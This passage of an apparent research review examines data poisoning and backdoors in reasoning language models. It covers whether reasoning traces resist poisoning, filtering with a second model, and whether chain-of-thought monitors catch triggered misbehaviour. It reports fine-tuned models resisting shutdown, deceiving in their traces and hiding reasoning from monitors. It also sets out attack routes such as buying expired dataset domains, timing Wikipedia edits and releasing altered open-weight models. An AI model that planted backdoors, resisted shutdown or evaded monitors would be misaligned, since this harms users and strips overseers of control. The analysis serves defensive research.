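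One of their variations comes close. For the last link in the chain, they made the answers wrong as well as the traces, and they kept correct answers for the other two links. On new prompts, 84% of the answers for the last link were diverted, compared with an average of 14% for the others. The same model, with the same reasoning ability, handled all three links, and the main difference was which answers it had seen in training. Its reasoning did not protect it once the training answers were wrong. The result doesn't quite settle the matter, because the model may have learned to produce the wrong kind of answer from the question without using the trace.

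Experiments on small models show that training can produce this kind of disconnect between reasoning and answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial school maths problems whose every step a program can check. In one version, they paired each problem with its correct answer but a reasoning trace from an unrelated problem. The model learned to write irrelevant traces, none of which passed the check, but it still correctly answered 82% of problems of the kind it had trained on.

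Most of the problems in that 82% were easy. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. A model trained on answers alone did slightly better, and one trained on proper traces scored 98.8% at fifteen operations. So the irrelevant traces didn't help the model, and without proper ones it could reliably solve only simple problems.

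*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of task. The results differ on how much a model loses when its traces are meaningless, but in both studies models learned to give right answers after such traces. Both used small models trained from scratch, whereas the poisoning experiment added 210 bad examples to the fine-tuning of a large pretrained model. The two studies therefore show that the simpler explanation could work, but not that it explains the poisoning result.

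The easy problems in this comparison may also matter for the larger model. A model that ignores its trace has to solve the problem again in the answer, which takes a line or two for large factorials. If the model did well on factorials but badly on the products of Lucas numbers, that would suggest it was ignoring its trace rather than correcting it, but the published tables do not break accuracy down by problem.

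On balance, the evidence suggests that training taught the model to ignore the bad traces. If so, the protection came from the correct answers in the data and owed little to reasoning. A developer who checks training answers forces the attacker to keep them correct, and the correct answers then counteract much of the poison. But this works only if the attacker's goal contradicts the correct answers. Chaudhari and colleagues reached success rates above 70% with clean answers, using goals such as product recommendations, which do not conflict with a correct answer to a chemistry problem.

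### An experiment to separate the two readings

The easiest test, which requires no new training, would be to take diverted traces from the poisoned model, put them into the clean reasoning model in place of its own, and let it answer. The clean model has never seen a bad trace followed by a correct answer to one of these problems, so if it still answers correctly, the protection existed before the poisoning. If it follows the trace to a wrong answer, the poisoned model must have learned to resist such traces.

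A second test would train a new model on the same poisoned traces but exclude the answers in those examples from the training objective, so that training raises only log Pr(z | x) for them. The model would learn to write the bad traces and would get no lesson about what to answer afterwards. The two readings predict different results:

| Test | If reasoning protects the model | If the poisoned examples taught it to ignore the trace |
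|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model with a diverted trace | Mostly correct answers | Mostly correct answers |
| Clean model with the same trace inserted | Mostly correct answers | Mostly wrong answers |
| Model trained on bad traces but not on the answers after them | Mostly correct answers | Mostly wrong answers |

Foerster and colleagues ran only the first of these, which can't distinguish the readings.

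*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three open reasoning models and measured how often an expected element disappeared from the response. In tests with 50 queries, each attempted 100 times per condition, the hints influenced the models' answers. This gives some reason to expect that a clean model would follow a diverted trace, although a hint is not the same as a long derivation of the wrong result.

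Researchers should run the test both with and without the last line of the inserted trace, to show whether that line or the rest of the trace has the effect. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that models tend to follow an answer stated in the trace even when their own correct computation contradicts it, so a clean model might copy the last line and ignore the rest. The two linked problems should also have different answers, which rules out most factorials paired with Fibonacci products. Both problems should be hard enough that the model can't easily solve them from scratch.

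### Filtering the data with another model

Foerster and colleagues also tried to detect the poisoned examples before training. They gave another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the full text of each example and asked it whether the reasoning contained any logical inconsistency. It flagged 43.9% of a sample of clean examples and 98.6% of the poisoned examples from the mathematical chain, but only 63.8% from the interval chain and 66.8% from the subsequence chain.

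Whether that makes a useful filter depends on the chain. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clean examples and 210 poisoned ones, removes everything the filter flags, and sees the same rates across the whole dataset. About 561 clean examples would remain. The rest follows by arithmetic:

| Poisoned chain | Poisoned examples left | Poison rate before | Poison rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 3 | 17.4% | 0.5% |
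| Interval | 76 | 17.4% | 11.9% |
| Subsequence | 70 | 17.4% | 11.1% |

For the mathematical chain, the filter would almost certainly defeat the attack, since even 30 poisoned examples had no effect. For the programming chains, it would remove nearly half of the good data and leave about a third of the poison. DeepSeek-R1 was probably less accurate on these because the linked problems are related, and solving one is often a reasonable step towards solving another. The researchers had the same trouble sorting the test results, so they read almost every trace for these two chains themselves.

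Foerster and colleagues treat the flagged clean examples as false alarms, but many of them may really contain flawed reasoning. When Muennighoff and colleagues had a language model grade their 1,000 solutions, it judged only 53.6% correct. They kept the wrong ones on purpose because they cared more about teaching the process of reasoning than the right results. The wrong solutions are not necessarily the flagged ones, since consistent reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. But flawed reasoning is too common in a dataset like this to be a sign of an attack. A filter that checked only the answers would do even worse, rejecting nearly half of the clean examples and none of the poisoned ones.

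In a second attempt, Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to sort the inconsistencies into groups, hoping the poison would form its own group. The model produced a long list of categories, such as wrong calculations, contradictions, and mishandled subsequences. Foerster and colleagues could recognise the poison in the list because they knew which problems they had used, but they doubt that anyone else could. They may be too pessimistic. Muennighoff and colleagues' clean set covers 50 subject areas, so 210 examples about a handful of nearly identical problems would stand out to someone who counted topics.

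The other objection is that checking takes a lot of computation. Each check took about 45 seconds. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,029 questions, which would take about a month to check one at a time. Running many checks at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. A developer with a pool that large could, however, discard 44% of the clean examples and still have enough left to train on, while someone with only 1,000 might not.

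## Whether the written reasoning reveals the backdoor

If poisoned examples get past a developer's filters, someone may still notice the backdoor in the reasoning trace that the finished model writes when the trigger appears. How much they notice depends on what the trace contains. Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices, the approval limit is £10,000, and a backdoor makes the model approve anything from a supplier called Northgate. Here are three traces it might write before approving an invoice for £20,000:

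| Kind of trace | Example | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Names the trigger | The supplier is Northgate, so the limit does not apply. | What sets off the backdoor |
| Gives a harmless-sounding excuse | The limit is £50,000, so this invoice is fine. | That a fact is wrong, if the reader checks it |
| Shows nothing | The limit is £10,000, so this invoice is too large. | That the approval contradicts the reasoning, if the reader compares them |

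An empty trace also reveals nothing about the backdoor. In other cases, the model may openly plan harm in its trace without mentioning the trigger, so a reader can see the misbehaviour but not its cause.

### Training without reasoning, testing with it

In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, on examples of harmful behaviour. They turned its reasoning off for training and on for testing. Because the training examples didn't show the model what to write in a trace before misbehaving, the researchers could see what it would write on its own. The set-up resembles an attack by someone who can contribute questions and answers but not reasoning.

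Some versions were trained without a trigger, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The harmful behavior spread well beyond those subjects. The fine-tuned model resisted being shut down in 10% of tests, up from 0% before fine-tuning, and its false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 45%. A control model trained on correct medical advice misbehaved far less. The fine-tuned model could reason before answering, but this did not prevent the bad answers.

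Chua and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4.1, monitor the traces and responses that came with misbehaviour. It flagged 76% of cases where the monitored model resisted shutdown, often because the trace contained an open plan to deceive. On questions about a command that deletes a computer's files, it flagged only 13% of cases, because the reasoning was harmless and the answer plainly contradicted it. It also flagged only 13% on questions about sleeping pills, where the monitored model typically gave an excuse, such as that five pills at once is a normal dose.

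The last figure is partly a result of the monitor's instructions. Chua and colleagues told it not to flag anything that required outside knowledge, because a real monitor can't verify every claim. A monitor using medical knowledge could have caught many of these excuses. The fine-tuned model apparently still had the right information, because its answers about sleeping pills went back to normal when the researchers replaced the usual conversation format with one that introduced an honest speaker.

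### When a model names its own trigger

Other versions misbehaved only when the prompt mentioned a certain country. Chua and colleagues looked at cases where this backdoor worked, and counted a trace as naming the trigger only if it described the country as decisive. Traces often met this standard, although the training examples contained no discussion of the trigger.

The written reasoning revealed the backdoor much more often when the training examples were openly unethical than when they contained subtly harmful medical advice. This is bad for defenders, because an attacker who wants to avoid attention would probably choose the subtle kind. But other differences between the two backdoors may also explain the result. The medical backdoor needed 30,000 training examples instead of 4,500, and the model often failed to learn it. The extra training damaged the model's reasoning, and the misleading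 explanations in the medical data may have taught it to write misleading reasoning.

In a later analysis by the same group, the versions without a trigger sometimes wrote about tricking the user when they explained themselves, while the backdoored ones usually kept a helpful tone and treated the trigger as a sign that the user wanted a bad outcome. A monitor that checks only for malice would miss this, because it would have to detect that the model is following an instruction nobody gave.

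These explanations may not describe the real cause. Some were plainly invented, such as the idea that fraud might be acceptable in the country concerned. A model about to give a bad answer might simply attribute it to whatever looks odd in the prompt. To check, the researchers gave one copy of Qwen3-32B a country as its trigger and another copy a year, then put both triggers in the same prompt in random order. Each copy mostly attributed its answer to its own trigger. A smaller DeepSeek model failed this test, so the ability to identify the trigger may depend on a model's size or training.

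The test is good evidence that the trace can identify the right trigger, but it doesn't show that the written explanation led to the answer. Chua and colleagues had trained the model to go from trigger to bad answer with no reasoning in between, so the trigger may have caused the explanation and the answer separately. This uncertainty hardly matters to someone hunting for backdoors, who can rerun the prompt without the suspected trigger and see whether the misbehaviour stops. It matters more to someone who hopes to prevent the bad answer by editing the trace.

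### Recognising a trigger and recalling it

A reasoning trace that mentions the trigger helps only after the trigger has appeared in a prompt. Developers testing a model before release don't know what trigger to type, and they can't get it by asking an ordinary poisoned model. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) poisoned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and asked each to guess its own trigger, using 100 prompts that did not contain it. For each prompt, they scored the best of up to 200 guesses from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger, and both models scored 0.

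Shen and colleagues blame the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't infer A from B. Adding reversed training examples, with the response before the prompt, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. Earlier researchers had more success with reversed examples, but on larger models and simpler backdoors.

A further round of reinforcement learning did get the model to identify its triggers. The model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to prompts that should not produce the bad behaviour, and the model received a higher reward if the behaviour appeared. After a while, it abruptly began proposing the right trigger. Shen and colleagues call this self-awareness, but it could also be a search, because one lucky guess followed by a large reward would produce the same sudden jump. Either way, the method could be useful as long as the developer already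 knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

The alternative is to monitor traces after release and wait for the trigger to appear. Suppose that 10 requests in a million contain the trigger, 7 of the resulting traces mention it, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary traces. Even if the monitor catches all 7, it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. An investigator might still find the 7, but only by comparing alarms and noticing that several contain the same strange reason.

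### Must a planned harm show in the trace?

A more general argument is that some backdoors must show up in the written reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning. So if a backdoor triggers a harmful act that needs a long plan, some of the planning should appear there.

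Training can link a trigger directly to a switch of language or a fixed wrong answer, so the model doesn't need to plan the response in its reasoning trace. *Reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization* suggests that pairs of prompts and outputs may be enough to teach simple behaviour, but that a backdoor may need many varied examples to produce competent behaviour in situations the attacker didn't foresee. The backdoors most useful to an ambitious attacker may therefore also be the ones that require visible reasoning.

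The *Thought Crime* backdoors were closer to memorised responses, but the models still often named the trigger in their reasoning traces. Korbak and colleagues would call this a propensity to think out loud rather than a necessity. It is useful to a monitor, but different training could remove it.

For the argument from necessity to protect anyone, three things have to be true:

1. The harmful act needs more reasoning than the model can do without writing.
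2. The part that gets written down includes the incriminating part.
3. A reader can recognise it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) combines the last two into a strict requirement that the trace contain the incriminating reasoning, in readable form, whenever a misaligned act requires reasoning. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that a trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

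#### How much can a model do without writing?

The first premise is getting weaker. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that some leading models already do useful computation that leaves no readable trace, though only on artificial tasks. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI's Astra model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in reply against "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both men helped write the 2025 paper with Korbak.

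A model that can solve a mathematics problem without written reasoning can't necessarily plan a long cyberattack that way. But which acts need written reasoning changes as models improve, so a backdoor that would have required a visible plan in 2025 may not require one in a newer model.

#### Does the incriminating part get written down?

The second premise has a more direct problem. A model may need its trace to do a task without needing it for the part that a monitor cares about. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with medical diagnoses, including one task in which models had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. Let p₁ be the probability of a correct answer with the fact in the prompt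 and p₀ the probability without it. When the fact helps, the share of correct answers that depended on it is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on the fact.

To make sure the reasoning was necessary, Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a reasoning trace. In those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact as a reason.

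Adding the missing fact only after the model had reasoned to a settled answer had just 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So the facts mostly influenced the answer during the reasoning, even though the model didn't give them as reasons. A trigger could bias long reasoning in the same way.

The formula is even more informative for a backdoor. If the bad behaviour almost never happens without the trigger, p₀ is close to zero and R is close to 1. Nearly every bad response to a prompt with the trigger then depends on the trigger, so the share of traces that name the trigger is a direct measure of how much the traces reveal.

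These experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and taking account of a patient's sex requires very little thought. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to reveal the monitored behaviour when that behaviour itself needs many consecutive steps. In earlier tests that probably met this condition, monitoring was almost perfect. The argument therefore applies only when the harmful part of the task is hard, and a monitor could still miss an easy harmful choice at the end of a difficult task.

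#### Can a reader recognise it?

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. But in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. More worryingly, *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that in tests where models continued to undermine research, the reasoning and output of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% and 8% for two earlier Claude models.

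None of those models had a planted backdoor. An attacker who supplies poisoned traces has an extra advantage, because supervised fine-tuning on those traces trains the model's reasoning directly, which Korbak and colleagues warn can make it less faithful. Severi, Mirza and colleagues (2026) found in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* that models can learn backdoors with harmless-looking reasoning, though less easily than backdoors whose reasoning shows the attack. It is unsurprising that models can learn them, given the disconnect between traces and answers that Foerster and colleagues observed.

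Developers can also train a model to reveal more in its written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues started with a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. A monitor caught 39.5% of its deceptive responses. They then rewarded the model for writing reasoning that made its responses easier to predict, without telling it which behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. After this training, the monitor caught 93.1% of deceptive responses, and the share of relevant conversations in which the model denied defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%. A backdoor would be harder to expose this way. If its trigger never appeared during the extra training, the model would practise explaining only its normal responses.

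## Who can place poisoned data, and what they would know

In almost every experiment so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it there first, and some attackers are much better placed to do this than others. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article can change a few words in a corpus they will never see, while someone who alters an open model and publishes the result controls everything in it. This table compares the attackers that researchers usually have in mind:

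| Attacker | What they can change | What they cannot see | Defences in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts text on the web | Some pages that may enter pretraining | Whether the developer collects the page and keeps it | Filters, removal of duplicates, all later training |
| Publisher of a dataset | Every example in it, including reasoning traces | Who trains on it, which model they use, what else they mix in | Inspection of the data, dilution, later training |
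| Contractor who supplies examples or preferences | Their own share of the work | Other people's contributions, later training | Audits, several workers on the same item, limits on each worker's share |
| Employee of the developer | Data, filters, rewards or weights, depending on the job | Perhaps some of their colleagues' checks | Access limits, review by colleagues, logs |
| Publisher of an altered model | Everything in the model | How people will use it or train it further | Using only the original developer's copy, scanning, limits on what the model can do |

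A backdoor is much easier to build if the attacker can test it and make changes. The publisher of an altered model can measure its attack success rate before release and train it again if the backdoor is unreliable. An employee might even be able to train the clean model f₀ and compare it with the poisoned one. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web would have to wait months for the finished model before they could test the trigger. If it failed, they would not know whether a filter had removed the text or the model hadn't learned from it.

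### Text on the public web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a very large dataset. They assumed an attacker with little money, little skill and no inside knowledge, who could change only what certain web addresses return, and they found two weaknesses such an attacker could exploit.

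One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired domains that it links to. Partly for copyright reasons, many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By then, some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys them can replace the images. In 2023, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets had the same problem, because collecting one takes so long that some domains expire before its release.

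Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and recorded requests for the images, but served no poisoned data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The most popular dataset, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, had at least 29 downloads a month, and LAION-400M had at least 10.

They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model to match images with text. The model gave the chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. The study is strong evidence that outsiders could get poison into these datasets, but weak evidence about backdoors in language models, because the model handled images and the error was tied to one particular picture rather than to a trigger. A company that crawls the web itself avoids this weakness, since it trains on the copy it collected, but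 anyone can publish a page and hope that the crawler finds it.

#### The Wikipedia estimate

The other weakness is more relevant to how language models are trained. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself twice a month, and developers train on these rather than on the live site. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a copy keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would copy each one.

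A malicious edit gets into the copy if it comes early enough to be there at that moment and late enough that no editor has undone it. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of edits that would succeed as

A = (1/n) × Σ (1 − rᵢ) × sᵢ

where n is the number of articles, rᵢ is the probability that an editor undoes the change to article i before the program reaches it, and sᵢ is 1 if the change comes in time and 0 if it comes too late. With the best timing, A was 0.065.

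Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, but the figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets in. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so an attacker would have to edit some 450,000 of them to reach 6.5%, and the site would probably block the attacker long before that. Carlini and colleagues also say that edit limits and bans would probably keep an attacker below 6.5%. The estimate is cautious in other ways, because it assumes the worst case for the attacker where the timing is uncertain and allows only one attempt per article. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and most of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

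In pretraining experiments, Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of ending up in a copy, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into it. That many edits would be conspicuous, but an attacker who chose neglected articles would need fewer.

An attacker who needed a fixed share of the corpus would have a harder time. English Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, a large public collection of text, so even 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would be about 0.1% of the Pile. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) used that rate to plant a backdoor that still made agents run an attacker's commands after clean post-training.

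#### What has changed since

Six of the datasets now come with a hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. The check rejects replaced images, but it also rejects many good ones. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Owners had resized or re-encoded many of the images that no longer matched. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

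For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each copy to give editors time to correct bad edits. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither idea would help much with a general crawl of the web, since no editor reviews the pages and there is no trusted earlier version to compare them with.

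Someone who posts on the web would also have difficulty poisoning reasoning traces. Their text enters mainly in pretraining, while most of the long traces that teach a model to reason come later, from models the developer chose. This protection may be weaker when developers train agents. They increasingly train cheaper agents on records of a stronger agent using real websites, and those records can include what the stronger agent wrote about each page. The owner of one of those websites could therefore influence the reasoning in the training data without writing any of it.

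### Shared datasets and paid contributors

The publisher of a dataset can write whole examples, including the question, the trace and the answer. The attacks by Foerster and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both need this access. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), who work on security at Microsoft, warn that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can lead to a coding agent running malicious commands on its user's machine.

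But the publisher has to guess how others will use the dataset. Foerster and colleagues trained on their small dataset ten times, while another developer might mix the data with a million examples from elsewhere and train on it once.

Selecting part of a dataset can also help the attacker. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the largest image datasets whole and more often used smaller collections taken from them. Suppose a dataset has a million examples and 100 of them, all about databases, are poisoned, a rate of 0.01%. If a company trains a specialised model on only the 2,000 examples about databases, the rate rises to 5%. The company may never have heard of whoever wrote the poisoned examples.

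A public dataset is protected mainly because anyone can inspect it, and the poisoned data remains as evidence as long as somebody keeps a copy. By contrast, a contractor's work is usually visible only to the developer.

A contractor who writes worked solutions can put bad reasoning directly into the training data. If the job is only to choose the better of two responses, the contractor can reward the attacker's behaviour only when one of the responses already shows it. That will almost never happen for a strange behaviour linked to a rare trigger. Ranking is more useful for strengthening something the model already does occasionally, such as writing careless code.

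Some developers, including the Olmo team, also rely little on human rankers, because they decide which response counts as better by which model wrote it. Where people do rank responses, each person's share is likely to be small. Someone who judged 500 of 200,000 pairs would control 0.25% of them. The developer can also give the same pair to several people and look for workers who often disagree with the rest, though a worker who ranks dishonestly only on rare prompts would be hard to spot.

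### Altered models

Publishing an altered model gives an outsider the most control for the least money. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in about an hour for less than $100.

*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Paxton-Fear first trained a model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when told to change back. She then used ten examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The model regularly produced the flaw, including for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

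The demonstration shows how easy it is to change a model, but it is weaker evidence about backdoors. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model writes the flaw into all sorts of code, ordinary security tests have a good chance of finding it. The article also doesn't give a success rate or the rate at which the original model made the same mistake. Using only ten examples is less remarkable than it sounds, because someone who runs the training can repeat them as often as necessary.

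AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a more precise backdoor. In the tests, all of the altered models' outputs contained malicious code when the task was to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models behaved normally on every other task tested. One person made them on a single graphics processor, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. Antipov also mentions that David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, made a model that secretly sent out data through its email tool when it worked on drug development.

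Someone with this much control doesn't need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent hidden malicious behaviour. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment in which two of Anthropic's models edited the weights of five small models that process images and text. Each backdoor cost less than $30 and required no training, and some changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. A successful attack through an altered model therefore shows that the finished model can contain a backdoor, but gives little evidence about whether an outsider could have produced it with data alone.

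A user who has the original model can compare its weights with those of the altered version, and Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can identify suspicious edits. Microsoft had already published research towards a scanner for open-weight models in February, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). However, many people download altered models because they are different. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names advertise that their tendency to refuse requests has been removed. Individuals upload most of these models, some of which have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the originals, so a change in the weights is not evidence of a backdoor.

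### Insiders and the developer itself

An employee who can edit only one data file is in much the same position as a dataset publisher, but probably knows what the filters look for and what training follows. An employee who runs the training has far more power, because they can add as much poison as they like, skip the filter, repeat the poisoned examples, and put them in the last stage so that no later training weakens the backdoor.

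*Kerkoporta* (2026) studies an attacker who controls both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for a coding agent that reasons. The researchers used about 15,000 coding tasks for fine-tuning and between 100 and 200 for reinforcement learning. This attacker can use the rewards to strengthen the backdoor during reinforcement learning, which an outsider's backdoor would have to survive. BoT and ShadowCoT also assume that the attacker controls training.

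Three of the five conditions for a working attack (access, enough examples and survival) are then easy to meet. The attacker still has to make the trigger change the answer despite the model's reasoning, and to hide the backdoor from colleagues and anyone who tests the model. In a large company, colleagues may be the greater obstacle, because training involves many people and leaves records, and somebody may ask why a dataset has changed.

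If the developer is the attacker, even that obstacle largely disappears. AISLE warns that someone could deliberately plant a backdoor in an open-weight model before its release. The same is true of a model that customers can use only through a website. Outside testers might examine the released model for months without trying the right trigger.

Publishing the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo 3, lets outsiders search it for poison, but they have to trust that the developer used the same data. Retraining the model on the published data would be a stronger check, but few people could afford it, and small differences between runs would make the new model harder to compare with the original.

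### The same poison rate can be easy or impossible

An attacker who adds k poisoned examples to N clean ones gets a poison rate of r = k/(N + k). To reach a given rate, they therefore need

k = rN / (1 − r)

examples. The following table takes the poison rates from earlier experiments and applies them to a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's, with about 2.27 million examples:

| Experiment | Poison rate | Poisoned examples used | Needed for 2.27 million clean examples |
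|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, lowest dose that worked | 5.7% | 60 | 136,000 |
| Foerster and colleagues, highest dose | 17.4% | 210 | 477,000 |
| BadThink | 30% | 150 | 973,000 |
| BoT | 50% | 200 | 2.27 million |

The person who publishes a dataset of 1,000 examples can easily replace 60 or even 210 of them, but a single contributor to the larger set could not realistically add 136,000. Even someone who had secretly written all of the roughly 83,000 WildChat prompts in Olmo 3's set would have supplied fewer than that, and would have controlled only the questions.

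What the experiment implies therefore depends on who the attacker is. Foerster and colleagues' results suggest that the publisher of a small reasoning dataset could plant a backdoor that shows up in most of the relevant traces, though in far fewer answers. The results give little reason to expect that a stranger would succeed by slipping a few examples into a large developer's data. An employee who controls the training could use any of the rates in the table.

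This assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, a patient outsider might be able to plant 210 of them.

### Do cheap experiments resemble real training?

A natural objection to demonstrations like Paxton-Fear's is that nobody builds a leading model this way. She took a finished model, trained it on ten examples and stopped. A large developer uses millions of examples, filters them, and continues with preference training and reinforcement learning. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* also says that large developers often curate their data, which makes access difficult. Smaller custom models, it adds, may be more exposed.

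Many users of open models do train them this way. A small company might follow the 1,000-example method of Muennighoff and colleagues, using a public dataset and its own documents. Fine-tuning is often the last stage, so a backdoor doesn't have to survive later training. The company is also less likely to have people who would read the model's reasoning traces or test for triggers.

Both points are right, because they concern different victims. The cheap demonstrations are good evidence that someone who downloads an altered model or a small dataset from a stranger is taking a real risk, but poor evidence that a stranger could backdoor a leading company's model. The reply also doesn't apply to a company that writes all of its own fine-tuning examples and starts from the original developer's weights, since that company isn't exposed to a poisoned dataset or an altered copy, however few examples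 it uses.

The two groups overlap somewhat, because large developers also use public datasets and traces from other developers' models. But poison that enters this way is part of a much larger mixture and has to get through whatever filtering and training follow.

### Demonstrations and known attacks

There is still no well-documented case of an attacker using poisoned data to plant a backdoor in a language model that people rely on. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for one by looking for websites that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match in the smaller dataset was a site whose new owner, a domain reseller, answered every request with an advertisement. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M.

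Criminals misuse model-sharing sites, but the reported cases involve malicious code rather than poisoned training data. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained hundreds of models that could run malicious code on the machine of anyone who downloaded them. A download can include program code as well as weights, and an attacker who uses that code doesn't have to train the model to do anything. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates an attack that uses only such code to steal secrets from the data of people who fine-tune the model. These cases show that attackers can get people to download harmful files, which is also the first step in spreading a model with a trained backdoor.

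The closest thing to a real case of data poisoning may be an online post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up*. The poster describes uploading a dataset of programming examples, 50 of them poisoned, in October 2025 and leaving it up for six months. The poster thought that a human reviewer would notice the problem in about 30 seconds but that nobody would review it. This is one person's unconfirmed account, and it describes a test rather than a crime. Downloads alone wouldn't show that any model had learned the backdoor, so the poster gave the poisoned examples a harmless marker that might later appear in a model's output.

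The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Carlini and colleagues could search for replaced images because they could compare them with the originals, or at least with measurements of the originals. Few people outside a commercial developer can examine its training data, and users have no reason to complain about a working backdoor until someone types the trigger. If a case is found, it will probably involve a public dataset or model, since other people can keep a copy and examine it.

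## How many poisoned examples are needed as the training set grows

An outsider who can plant only a few hundred examples threatens a large developer only if a few hundred are enough, however much clean data surrounds them. Suppose an attacker puts 250 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, and the developer then keeps adding clean data until there are a million clean examples. What happens to the backdoor depends on what drives its success:

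| If success depends on | Effect of the extra clean data |
|---|---|
| The poison rate | The rate falls from 2.4% to 0.025%, and the attacker needs 25,000 poisoned examples to restore it |
| The poison count | None, so 250 examples still work if they worked before |
| The contrast between poisoned and clean examples | The backdoor may get stronger, if the new examples resemble the poison but lack the trigger |

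Experiments support all three views. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in how often the trigger appears in the clean data and how closely that data resembles the poisoned examples.

### A near-constant number of documents

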